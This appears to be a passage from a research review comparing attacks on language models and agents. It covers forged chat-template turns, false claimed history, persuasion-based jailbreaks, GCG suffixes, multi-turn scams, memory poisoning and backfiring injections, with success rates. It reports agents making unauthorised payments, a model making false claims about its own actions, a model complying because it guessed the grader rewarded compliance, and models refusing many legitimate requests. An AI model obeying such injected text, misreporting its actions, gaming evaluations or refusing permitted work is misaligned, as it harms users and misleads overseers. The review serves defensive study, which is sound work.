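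Claude Opus 5 ignored the plain instruction in all six trials and obeyed it in all six when it came in a genuine user message. When forged markers surrounded the instruction, the model obeyed in two of six trials with one style of marker and five of six with another. Deleting only the markers brought the rate back to zero. This well-matched control supports Ye and colleagues' finding that models can mistake who is speaking, although six trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

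The largest model in the test, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion parameters and failed 80 of 90 trials. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters resisted everything the researcher tried. A larger model therefore doesn't always resist better, but this comparison can't show that size has no effect, because the two models come from different companies and differ in their training data, safety training and design. Mistral Large 3 also uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the difference in scale is smaller than the totals suggest.

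Mistral Large 3 also obeyed the instruction when there were no forged markers. Its failures therefore show that it tends to follow instructions in tool results, not that forged markers deceived it.

A fairer test of size would compare models that one company trained in the same way. The 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss each failed 80 of 90 trials. Those rates are so close to the maximum that it would have been hard to see whether greater size made a model more vulnerable. Three models in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family failed 94%, 83% and 34% of the time, in order of increasing size. This is evidence that greater size helped within that family, but the researcher suspects that Nvidia gave its flagship more safety training, which could also explain the result.

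The small samples add to the uncertainty. The researcher ran each condition six times per model, and a model that fails a third of the time would still pass all six trials about 9% of the time if the trials were independent. Repeating the same few instructions also reveals little about how a model would respond to different ones. Some models also identified the trials as a possible test. One with 397 billion parameters identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials but complied in 39, sometimes after reasoning that the evaluation rewarded compliance. Some of its failures may therefore reflect a guess about the grader rather than confusion about who was speaking.

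### Claimed history and forged turns

None of these studies directly compares a claimed history with a forged turn. That would require testing the same false agreement once in the user's own message and once in a forged assistant message, with everything else, including the final request, kept the same.

Miao, Li and colleagues compared presenting a forged exchange as separate turns with putting all of it into one user message. The average success rate was 78.7% with separate turns, 74.6% in one message with the speakers labelled, and 74.8% in one message without labels. The effect varied by model. On Llama-3-8B, success fell from 69.0% with separate turns to 56.0% with one unlabelled message, while on QwQ-32B it rose from 82.0% to 86.0%.

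Even the unlabelled message contained the whole harmful reply, so the model could build on that text regardless of who had written it. Someone who only claims that an earlier reply existed gives the model no such text. The similar rates are therefore little evidence of how claimed history affects a model.

These results also seem to conflict with the control that Wei and colleagues ran, in which removing the speaker markers largely eliminated the effect on most models. The tasks may explain the difference, since a forged opinion matters only if the model treats it as its own, whereas a half-finished answer is useful whoever wrote it. The researcher behind the informal test also noticed that models seemed far more resistant when the researcher pasted transcripts into a command-line tool by hand, perhaps because the models read the transcript as a document to analyse.

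Other experiments combine the two tactics or test something slightly different. When Giovanny and colleagues forged an answer, they also had the user remind the model of it, so the rates of 0.0% to 2.5% are for both tactics together. Kaya and colleagues, in their work on chatbot plugins, tested identical text in each of the two places, but the text was instructions rather than claims about the past.

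*Knowledge After Collapse*, a 2026 study of how context affects the facts that models report, provides part of the method for the missing experiment. It uses fixed acknowledgements and filler of matching length to keep its conversations comparable. The same controls could keep a forged promise from gaining an advantage just by making the conversation longer. Testing a claim alone, a forged promise alone, both, and neither would also show whether the tactics reinforce each other.

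Even without such a test, there are reasons to expect different results. A model can compare a customer's claim with the conversation it has received, and if a promise that should appear there is missing, that is evidence against the claim. A forged promise changes the record the model would check. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) classifies attacks accordingly, by the part of the input that the attacker has to change. Software that verifies the stored history could catch the forged promise, but not a customer's false statement about last week.

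## Tests on agents that combine history with persuasion or urgency

The clearest tests of whether two tactics reinforce each other compare an attack with neither tactic, with each one alone, and with both. These tests target AI agents, which attackers usually reach through indirect prompt injection.

An attacker who plants text in an email to an agent usually has one chance, unlike someone jailbreaking a chatbot, who can read each refusal and try again. The agent reads the email once and the attacker never sees the reply, so any persuasion or false history has to fit into that email. The attacker also wants an action, such as a bank transfer, instead of an answer, so researchers can score success from the agent's tool calls.

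### Forged roles and persuasive dialogue

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, placed hostile instructions in tool results from two public benchmarks for agents, InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (389 cases). They planted either a single instruction, preceded by an order to ignore everything earlier, or a seven-turn dialogue that led up to the same instruction. They wrote each version either as plain text or in an imitation of the model's chat template, which made it look like real system, user and assistant messages.

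GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues. In a typical one, an invented user explains an ordinary problem, such as a colleague who can't open a shared folder from home, and breaks the request into harmless-looking steps. An invented assistant then agrees to carry them out along with its original task. The dialogue combines persuasion with a forged agreement, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Alibaba's Qwen-3 obeyed the single plain instruction in 8.5% of InjecAgent cases. Turning the instruction into a plain-text dialogue raised this to 10.7%, a gain of 2.2 points. Keeping the single instruction but forging the roles raised it to 39.4%, a gain of 30.9 points. If each change had the same effect with or without the other, the combined attack would succeed at this rate:

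8.5 + 2.2 + 30.9 = 41.6%

The actual rate was 65.9%, which was 24.3 points higher. The dialogue made little difference as plain text, but added 26.5 points when the roles were forged.

Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed the opposite pattern. Its rates were 15.7% for the single plain instruction, 17.2% for the plain dialogue and 67.4% for the single instruction with forged roles. If the effects of dialogue and forged roles simply added up, the combination would have reached 68.9%. It reached 61.0%, which is 7.9 points lower and also below the rate for forged roles without the dialogue.

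The same calculation for all six models that Chang and colleagues tested this way gives mixed results:

| Model | InjecAgent: predicted | Actual | Difference (points) | AgentDojo: predicted | Actual | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 45.9% | 88.3% | +42.4 | 18.0% | 11.1% | −6.9 |
| Qwen-3 | 41.6% | 65.9% | +24.3 | 98.2% | 80.5% | −17.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 57.4% | 71.5% | +14.1 | 37.5% | 48.1% | +10.6 |
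| Grok-2 | 2.8% | 10.4% | +7.6 | 36.9% | 24.7% | −12.2 |
| GPT-oss | 14.3% | 16.9% | +2.6 | 54.7% | 55.5% | +0.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 68.9% | 61.0% | −7.9 | 35.7% | 13.9% | −21.8 |

The tactics reinforce each other on only some models, and for three of the six, whether they do depends on the benchmark. Only GLM-4.5 shows a clear reinforcing effect on both benchmarks. The differences for GPT-oss are small enough to be due to chance.

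Some of the other differences need careful interpretation. On AgentDojo, the plain dialogue alone succeeded 60.9% of the time on Qwen-3, so the prediction of 98.2% left almost no room for a surplus. Combining the effects as odds, which accounts for the 100% ceiling, predicts about 90%, still well above the actual 80.5%. Llama-4's large surplus on InjecAgent arose mainly because the plain dialogue cut success from 50.1% to 16.6%. With forged roles, the dialogue added only 8.9 points. The dialogue also lacked the blunt order to ignore earlier instructions, which Llama-4 may be prone to obeying.

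On average across both benchmarks, forging the roles raised the success rate of the single instruction from 10.2% to 39.0% and that of the dialogue from 13.8% to 45.6%. Chang and colleagues cite the second increase as evidence of a "strong synergy", but the combination's success rate is only about 3 points higher than the 42.7% expected if the separate effects were added together.

Of the kinds of persuasion the researchers compared, time pressure and social punishment generally worked best and negotiation worked worst. Longer dialogues were no more successful than shorter ones, which is some evidence against the "compliance drift" that Mukkavalli described in his combined attack. However, a forged dialogue arrives all at once and may not affect a model the way a live one would.

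A successful attack may still be easy to notice if it stops the agent from finishing the user's task. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of users' tasks on AgentDojo without an attack and 27.5% under the combined attack. Kimi-K2 completed 69.9% under the combined attack and 35.0% when the single instruction came with forged roles. On Kimi-K2, the dialogue made the attack less successful but also less disruptive, perhaps because it included an instruction to finish the user's task as well.

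To forge roles, an attacker needs some idea of the model's chat template, which many companies don't publish. Templates from related open models can be close enough. Using the template from OpenAI's openly available GPT-oss raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1% on AgentDojo.

### True details from an earlier conversation

An attacker who can read a conversation can attach a continuity cue to a real event instead of inventing a history. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who sees an ordinary exchange between a user and an agent, can't change it, and later plants one message that cites a true detail from it. For example, if a customer's refund for a kettle failed because of a bank error, the attacker could post a product review that mentions the failed refund and presents a payment to the attacker's account as the way to complete it.

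Han and colleagues had a language model write short conversations, based on customer-service records, in which a task remained unfinished. Their attack succeeded in 33.8% of AgentDojo cases on Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard attack and 32.3% for ChatInject. It also had the highest success rate on the three other models in the comparison, from 11.2% on GLM-5.1 to 41.1% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gain over the standard attack is more convincing than the lead over ChatInject, which is small, and the researchers warn that differences between their test runs limit such comparisons.

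The abstract gives a much higher success rate on AgentDojo, 67.4%, but this figure seems to come from the wrong column of the results table. For ContextLure, the table reports that 33.8% of attacks succeeded, the agent completed 67.4% of users' tasks while under attack, and both happened in 16.3% of cases. The introduction repeats 67.4% as the success rate of the strongest condition, but the paper reports higher rates elsewhere, including 74.7% on banking tasks.

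Han and colleagues also compared three ways of wording the attack with a low-key message that cited nothing from the conversation. In 74 matched AgentDojo cases, wording that used a true detail to press for prompt action raised success by 14.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 28.4). Wording that stressed importance lowered it by 1.4 points. Wording that claimed both urgency and a serious consequence raised it by 1.4 points, so adding urgency did not reliably help. On InjecAgent, all three raised success by 39.9 to 46.5 points. The low-key message had neither the persuasive wording nor the true detail, so these gains combine the effects of both.

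In another comparison, the attack succeeded 24.6% of the time with neither a true detail nor persuasive rewriting, 29.5% with the detail alone, 38.0% with the rewriting alone, and 44.6% with both. Most of the gain came from the rewriting. The combined rate was 1.7 points above the 42.9% predicted by adding the separate effects. The paper gives no sample sizes for these figures, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

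On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, urgent wording with a detail about the user's task succeeded 84.0% of the time. The other 17 combinations of wording, type of detail and model succeeded 27.6% to 50.4% of the time, so the 84.0% result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Checking the conversation record would not expose this attack, because the cited event really happened. The record would show that the refund failed, but not that anyone had approved a payment to a different account.

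Some assistants also save facts about a user for later sessions, so an attacker can plant a false history that lasts. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, placed text in documents to make assistants save invented facts. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 meant to influence an agent's actions. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. An automated search had refined the planted text, so these rates are weak evidence of how well ordinary persuasion would work.

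### What human attackers achieved

Researchers designed the attacks in these benchmarks in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 33.8% for ContextLure. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, and the total included exploratory attempts that participants never submitted for judging. But participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker often can't.

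Attempts that promised rewards or threatened punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that attempts used four strategies on average, so the small difference may not be due to the threats and promises. They also reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Those with fake user and assistant messages worked about 30% of the time, among the highest rates for any strategy. This suggests that attacks with forged turns transfer well between models, but most of the selected attacks had originally succeeded against weaker models.

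### Scams that unfold over many messages

Fraudsters who contact an agent through a messaging app can keep talking to it. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 320 scams of this kind, half in Chinese and half in English, which they designed with advice from anti-fraud specialists. Each agent managed a simulated user's money, contacts and accounts. GPT-5.4 played the fraudster and changed its approach when the agent resisted.

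In one scam, a fraudster poses as the user's mother and writes in panic that the user's father is in hospital. The fraudster mentions the father's recent blood pressure reading and earlier transfers between family members, which match the user's records. The fraudster asks for $50 for parking and food, then for larger sums, and eventually for a password. The scam combines emotional framing with real family history, and each payment makes the next request look like part of the same emergency.

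An attack counted as successful if the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information. The researchers also recorded how much money the agent lost. In a second version of each scam, the fraudster's messages also included direct orders to the agent, such as an order to ignore its safety rules. The table gives results for six of the 11 models on the Chinese tasks.

| Model | Scam alone: success | Average loss per task | Scam with injected orders: success | Average loss per task |
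|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | ¥67 | 42.5% | ¥437 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 | 68.8% | ¥496 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 | 15.6% | ¥46 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | ¥1,207 | 48.8% | ¥506 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | ¥1,737 | 82.5% | ¥1,170 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | ¥3,536 | 86.2% | ¥891 |

Injected orders raised the success rate on eight of the 11 models and lowered it on three. On Opus 4.6 they also lowered it in English, from 40.6% to 23.8%. He and colleagues suggest that recognising the injected order made Opus 4.6 more cautious about the whole conversation, but they did not test this.

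On Qwen3-8B, injected orders slightly raised the success rate but cut the average loss by three quarters. The researchers think the orders interrupted the gradual build-up, so the agent either paid a small sum early or became suspicious before the large requests arrived.

The agents had standing instructions to verify suspicious requests, but no model checked more than 32% of the claims it could have checked. Checking did not always help, because in the hardest tasks accomplices answered the agent's calls. In one such task, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, got the same false story from each, and sent $6,550.

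Fraud succeeded much more often in tasks where the agent could no longer reach anyone who would tell the truth. From this, He and colleagues conclude that the ability to verify claims is the main defence. However, the fraudster in those tasks also knew much more about the user and made more requests, so the agent's inability to verify claims may explain only part of the rise.

A low success rate can also come from general reluctance. When real contacts calmly made legitimate requests in Chinese, GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of them and completed only 27.5%. Opus 4.6 refused 37.5%. In the scams, Opus 4.6 also made 195 false claims about its own actions, such as saying it had called the police or sent money.

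The study didn't test the scams without emotional pressure, so it can't show how much that pressure contributed. This matters because the experiments on emotional language alone found only small effects on compliance with harmful requests. The nearest comparison is with scams that language models wrote. The best set of these succeeded 31.3% of the time on Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3% for the human-designed scams. The machine-written scams lacked emotional build-up, but they also demanded implausible sums and cited nonexistent records.

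### Injections that backfire

Opus 4.6 reacted even more strongly against injected text in an experiment on product recommendations. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for a ranking. Four documents covered the target brand, Edifier, and Paeng altered one of them. The persuasive version added an emotional story, a false claim of expert authority and claims to be up to date. The injected version added a hidden instruction to recommend the product. A combined version had all of these, a sensational opening and about three times as much text. The table shows how often each model put the target product in its top two.

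| Model | Original document | Persuasive version | Injected version | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

Persuasion alone raised Sonnet 4.6's recommendation rate by 44 points, and the injected instruction alone lowered it by 18. Adding those effects to the original 26% predicts 52% for the combined version, but the actual rate was 2%. On GPT-4o-mini, the two additions reinforced each other, with an actual rate of 67% against a predicted 47%. The extra length and sensational opening could also have affected the rates, so this is not a true four-way test. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 recommended the product slightly more often when Paeng lengthened the document with genuine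 reviews.

The altered document hurt the Edifier earbuds more than replacing it did. When Paeng replaced it with a review of another brand, Opus 4.6 still recommended the earbuds 28% of the time, based on the three other documents. With the combined version present, the model never recommended them in 50 trials. It ranked other brands higher, without refusing or giving a warning.

Paeng repeated the test with two other brands, altering one of each brand's own documents. Opus 4.6's recommendations of Apple's earbuds fell from 76% to 42%. Its recommendations of Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, which could be due to chance. Altering an Apple document did not significantly change how often the Claude models recommended Edifier's earbuds, so the penalty seems to fall on the brand whose document contains the injection. Paeng attributes the penalty to safety training that teaches a model to treat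 injected instructions as a violation. But the GPT models also have safety training, and Haiku 4.5 showed no such drop, so the cause must be more specific than safety training in general.

In this experiment, the models only ranked products, and Paeng gave them the documents directly instead of letting an agent search for them. If shopping agents behave the same way, a company could harm a competitor by planting a crude injection in a review that praises the competitor's product.

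## Social tactics and technical adversarial prompts compared

The persuasive messages, forged promises and scams described so far are written in language that a person could follow and perhaps fall for. A technical adversarial prompt contains text that a person could not follow, such as the meaningless string of characters at the end of the refund request. If this difference matters, it should affect properties that researchers can measure, such as how much skill and computing an attack needs, whether it requires access to a model's internals, whether it works on other models, whether a filter detects it, and whether it still works after rewording.

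### Suffixes found by search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in 2023, is the standard example of a technical attack. It appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and searches for the suffix that makes a compliant reply most likely. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing each token would affect the output, tests a batch of promising replacements and keeps the best one. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

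Searching for an adversarial suffix takes a lot of computing but little human skill once the program is written. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran the search for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, or up to 128,000 in total. The search also needs the model's gradients, which outsiders can calculate only for models with public weights. To attack a closed model such as GPT-4, an attacker has to find a suffix on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one.

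Writing a manipulative message by hand needs none of this. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack a small Italian-English model, and collected 1,364 adversarial conversations, about 28 per student. These figures show how quickly people can produce attempts, but don't measure how well the attempts work.

Automated persuasion can also require a lot of computing power. Feng, Wu and colleagues' *PsychJail* (2026) trained a small attacker model on thousands of example conversations in which a model with 405 billion parameters took part, then improved the attacker through 500 rounds of trial and error on specialised hardware. The attacker's messages read like ordinary conversation, but producing them took more expertise than most scammers have.

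### Persuasion and algorithms in 2024

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, compared the two approaches on models from 2023. They listed 40 persuasion techniques from fields such as psychology and marketing, and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using any of them.

They first sent 33,600 rewritten requests to GPT-3.5. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, while threats generally did poorly. Results also varied by topic. Negative emotional appeals worked better for requests about political campaigning than for requests about practising law without a licence, where logical appeals were highly effective.

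The main test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each request, a program tried the 40 techniques in turn, each in a new conversation, until a rewrite succeeded or it had gone through the list ten times. It succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama-2 and GPT-4, and on 94% with GPT-3.5. The table compares the success rates after three passes through the list with those of GCG and PAIR. In PAIR, one language model repeatedly revises a readable prompt for another.

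| Attack | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewrites | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

GCG matched persuasion on GPT-3.5 and failed completely on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added protection after GCG became public. If so, the result is better evidence of how quickly a well-known attack stops working than of how technical attacks perform in general.

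Zeng and colleagues also suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable to persuasion because they understand it better. But after three passes, persuasion had worked on GPT-4 for only one more request out of 50 than on GPT-3.5. It never worked on either Claude model, so a developer's safety training may matter more than a model's ability to follow an argument.

### Readable prompts and filters

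Filters can detect gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 24 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was the same as in a choice among 24 equally likely tokens.

In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of attack prompts with GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Persuasive prompts scored 23.6 and GCG prompts scored 15,896. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026), persuasive prompts scored between 17 and 80, so a perplexity filter with a threshold of about 175 blocked none of them.

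This is the clearest measured difference between persuasion and GCG, but it doesn't apply to every technical attack. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also tested a crude attack that adds the opening words of an agreeable reply after the request. Those words aren't persuasive, yet the prompts had a perplexity of only 52.5 and would have passed the same filter.

### Different weak points in different models

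Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues rewrote 520 harmful requests according to each of Cialdini's seven principles and tested the rewrites on six open models. They counted a request as a success if any of its seven rewrites worked. For comparison, they also tried one logical appeal per request, using Zeng and colleagues' method.

| Model | Plain request | Any of seven persuasive rewrites | One logical appeal | GCG |
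|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 31.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 33.9% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 22.7% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 39.2% | 1.4% |

The single logical appeal beat GCG on every model, so persuasion's advantage here can't be due to extra attempts. It also beat the seven other rewrites combined on four models. Logical argument apparently worked better than appeals to friendship, scarcity or a shared identity, although a different program wrote those rewrites.

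Scarcity was the most effective principle on Vicuna and both Llama models, while authority was the most effective on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the least effective on Llama 3. Commitment ranked fifth or sixth on every model, although it had the largest effect in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 experiment. This is probably because a single rewritten message can only refer to an earlier commitment, whereas the conversations in that experiment included an earlier answer.

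PsychJail found similar variation with a more adaptive attacker. At each turn, the attacker privately noted whether the target had recognised its last tactic, chose a technique from Zeng and colleagues' list, and wrote a message. Feng and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attackers' average success rate was 87.3%, compared with 63.6% for the best single-prompt attack.

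The closest rival, TROJail, reached 86.2%. It also learns from whole conversations, but it doesn't choose from a list of persuasion techniques. Persuasion theory and PsychJail's other design choices together therefore added only about one percentage point over a general multi-turn attacker.

Feng and colleagues then calculated how often a message using each technique produced the first success in a conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, logical appeals worked 53% of the time and storytelling 38%, but appeals to shared values only 2%. Qwen2.5-7B was most vulnerable to storytelling (63%), and Gemma-2-9B was vulnerable to little else. On Mistral-7B, techniques based on commitments and relationships produced 7.8% of the successes, at least three times their share on any other model.

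These figures describe what the attacker learned to use, so they may underrate techniques it rarely tried. It never used 13 of the 40, including reciprocity and social punishment. The conclusions also depend on the categories, because Zeng and colleagues classify storytelling as an emotional technique. A success rate for "emotional" attacks that includes storytelling could be much higher than one limited to distress or guilt.

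Persuasion transferred fairly well among these small models. When Feng and colleagues replayed successful conversations word for word on the other three models, the attacks worked 41% to 67% of the time, depending on the original target. The attacker trained on Gemma-2-9B succeeded 84.6% of the time on the other models, while the one trained on Mistral-7B succeeded 57.2% of the time. Mistral-7B was the easiest target, so its attacker may have learned tactics that only worked on that model.

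### Gradual pressure and first-turn success

Mukkavalli's "compliance drift" suggests that an attacker has to gradually weaken a model's resistance. Several automated attacks follow the same idea, including Crescendo, which begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden topic. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that starts with innocuous text containing hints about the goal. The attacker then repeatedly asks the model to expand on whichever parts of its own replies come closest to that goal.

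The Echo Chamber attack resembles a continuity cue based on a real conversation. On 12 harmful tasks, it succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo and 9.5% for DAN, an old single-prompt attack that never worked on the GPT models. Most of the researchers work for NeuralTrust, a security company. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the attacks and judged the results.

In a manual test, Alobaid and colleagues succeeded in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. When a model refused, they usually edited their last message and resent it. On a typical chat website, this replaces the old exchange and removes the refusal from the history the model receives, so an ordinary user can partly shape that history without forging anything.

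PsychJail's results suggest that attacks don't need to weaken a model's refusals gradually. For all four models, the median successful attack worked on the first turn. The opening message succeeded on 63% to 71% of requests, and four more turns raised the totals to between about 80% and 95%.

The attacker succeeded quickly partly because Feng and colleagues divided its reward by the turn number during training, so a success on the second turn earned half as much as one on the first. The results show that a well-chosen opening could achieve most of what a five-turn conversation did on these models, but they don't show that people would succeed so quickly.

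Each extra turn also gives an attacker another chance to succeed. Alobaid and colleagues cite earlier arguments that some multi-turn attacks work no better than repeated sampling, and that many can fit into a single prompt. A fair test of gradual pressure would compare a five-turn conversation with five separate opening messages.

### Newer models and the role of context

Chen and colleagues tested more recent models, up to GPT-5.1. Their attack, Blueprint, ran for up to four turns. A search program chose among 18 kinds of social influence, including authority, urgency and rapport. A separate "worldview simulation" module kept a consistent story about who was asking, where and why. They compared Blueprint with 11 other attacks on 80 harmful requests. The other attacks included two technical ones: CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, and Mousetrap, which wraps it in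 a chain of reasoning steps.

| Model | Blueprint | CodeAttack | Mousetrap | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 20.0% | 52.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 22.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 75.0% | 3.8% | 47.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.5% | 52.5% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

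Newer models are still vulnerable to social attacks, but to widely varying degrees. Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 resisted both technical attacks, but Blueprint worked on it more than half the time, while GPT-OSS-120B was more vulnerable to the technical attacks. These results may not apply to the several models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.1.

Blueprint also had resources that a person typing a message lacks. It could try up to 24 strategies for each request, and the reported average of 2.46 queries covers only the final conversation, not the search that led to it. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the attacks, judged the results and was also one of the targets.

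Chen and colleagues tested the attack on GLM-4.7 with parts removed to see which mattered. Removing the background story lowered the success rate from 75.0% to 68.8%, a difference of five requests. But the full attack succeeded only 70.0% of the time when it was the baseline in another of their experiments, so the story's effect may be no larger than the variation between runs.

Removing the techniques that made the request concrete and easy to act on cut the success rate to 56.2%, and removing promises of a benefit cut it to 57.5%. Removing either rapport or pressure lowered it by only 3.8 points. On this model, making a request look like a clearly defined task mattered more than making it emotional.

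### The MLCommons benchmark

Researchers usually compare their own attack with rivals that they have less reason to optimise. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, invented none of the attacks in its comparison. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten using known single-message attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% for the rewritten ones.

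Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 35.7%. Wrappers and schemas, which place a request inside a structured format, reached 32.8%. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The top two categories include both a social tactic, role-play, which is readable fiction, and a technical one, schemas, which are formatting. The rate for encodings may be low partly because some models failed to decode the request, not because they recognised it as harmful.

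The benchmark has no result for "content framing and deception", the category closest to the tactics studied here, because the automated evaluator couldn't handle the attack chosen to represent it. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether such attacks work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection techniques, lists fiction, hypothetical questions, requests hidden inside other tasks or documents, and commitment under this category.

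The evaluator's error rates also make the reported figures hard to interpret. On human-labelled answers, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have reported at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe in every benchmark category, but every reported figure is lower. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge, so these error rates cannot be used to correct the ranking.

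Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks, as Opus 4.6 seemed to do with injected text, but Maple and colleagues could not rule out misunderstood prompts or evaluator errors as the cause.

### Judges, requests and repeated attempts

Nguyen and colleagues show how much a ranking of attacks can depend on how replies are scored. They tested eight attacks on three small open models, using the 50 requests that Zeng and colleagues used, and scored the replies in three ways. A keyword check counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences estimated how risky each reply was. A language model, Qwen3-30B, rated how specific and convincing each reply was. The table gives averages for the three models.

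| Attack | Keyword check | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewrites | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

GCG's success rate was slightly higher than persuasion's by the keyword check and three times as high by the classifier, but only half as high by the language-model judge. Translation went from first place to last. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to translated requests and found that 31 only turned the request back into English, which avoids refusal phrases without helping anyone.

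The language-model judge is the most plausible of the three because it takes into account whether an answer is useful, but it may have favoured persuasion. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts, and each request had five of them but only one GCG prompt.

The choice of requests can have a similar effect. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the AutoDAN-Turbo attack beat the ReNeLLM attack by 22 points on HarmBench but trailed it by 2 points on JailbreakBench.

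More attempts can also make a weak attack look strong. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Zeng and colleagues' 88% success rate on GPT-4 doesn't show how likely a single persuasive message is to succeed, because three passes through their list of techniques allowed up to 120 prompts per request. If each prompt had a 1.75% chance of working, at least one of 120 independent attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. Their prompts were not independent, however, and on GPT-3.5 some techniques worked more than 60% of the time for certain topics.

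As a control, Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repeating plain requests. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when they sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. Zeng and colleagues reached 68% on the same model and requests with up to 120 persuasive prompts. The studies used different judges and settings, but much of the 68% could have come from the number of attempts.

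### Delivery and content

It is also hard to show that a persuasive prompt succeeds because of its meaning. One test is to paraphrase the prompt, which changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. When Zeng and colleagues had their prompts paraphrased, success fell from 92% to 34% on Llama-2 and to 60% on GPT-4. Selection probably explains part of the drop, because their program had stopped at a prompt that happened to work for each request, while the paraphrases were not selected for success. Chen and colleagues found no drop on GLM-4.7, where success was 76.8% with paraphrasing and 70.0% without it.

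A prompt can also look persuasive to a person but affect a model in another way. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning made a readable argument for compliance, but it lost most of its effect when they kept the argument and changed the style. Its success depended on a style that few human readers would notice.

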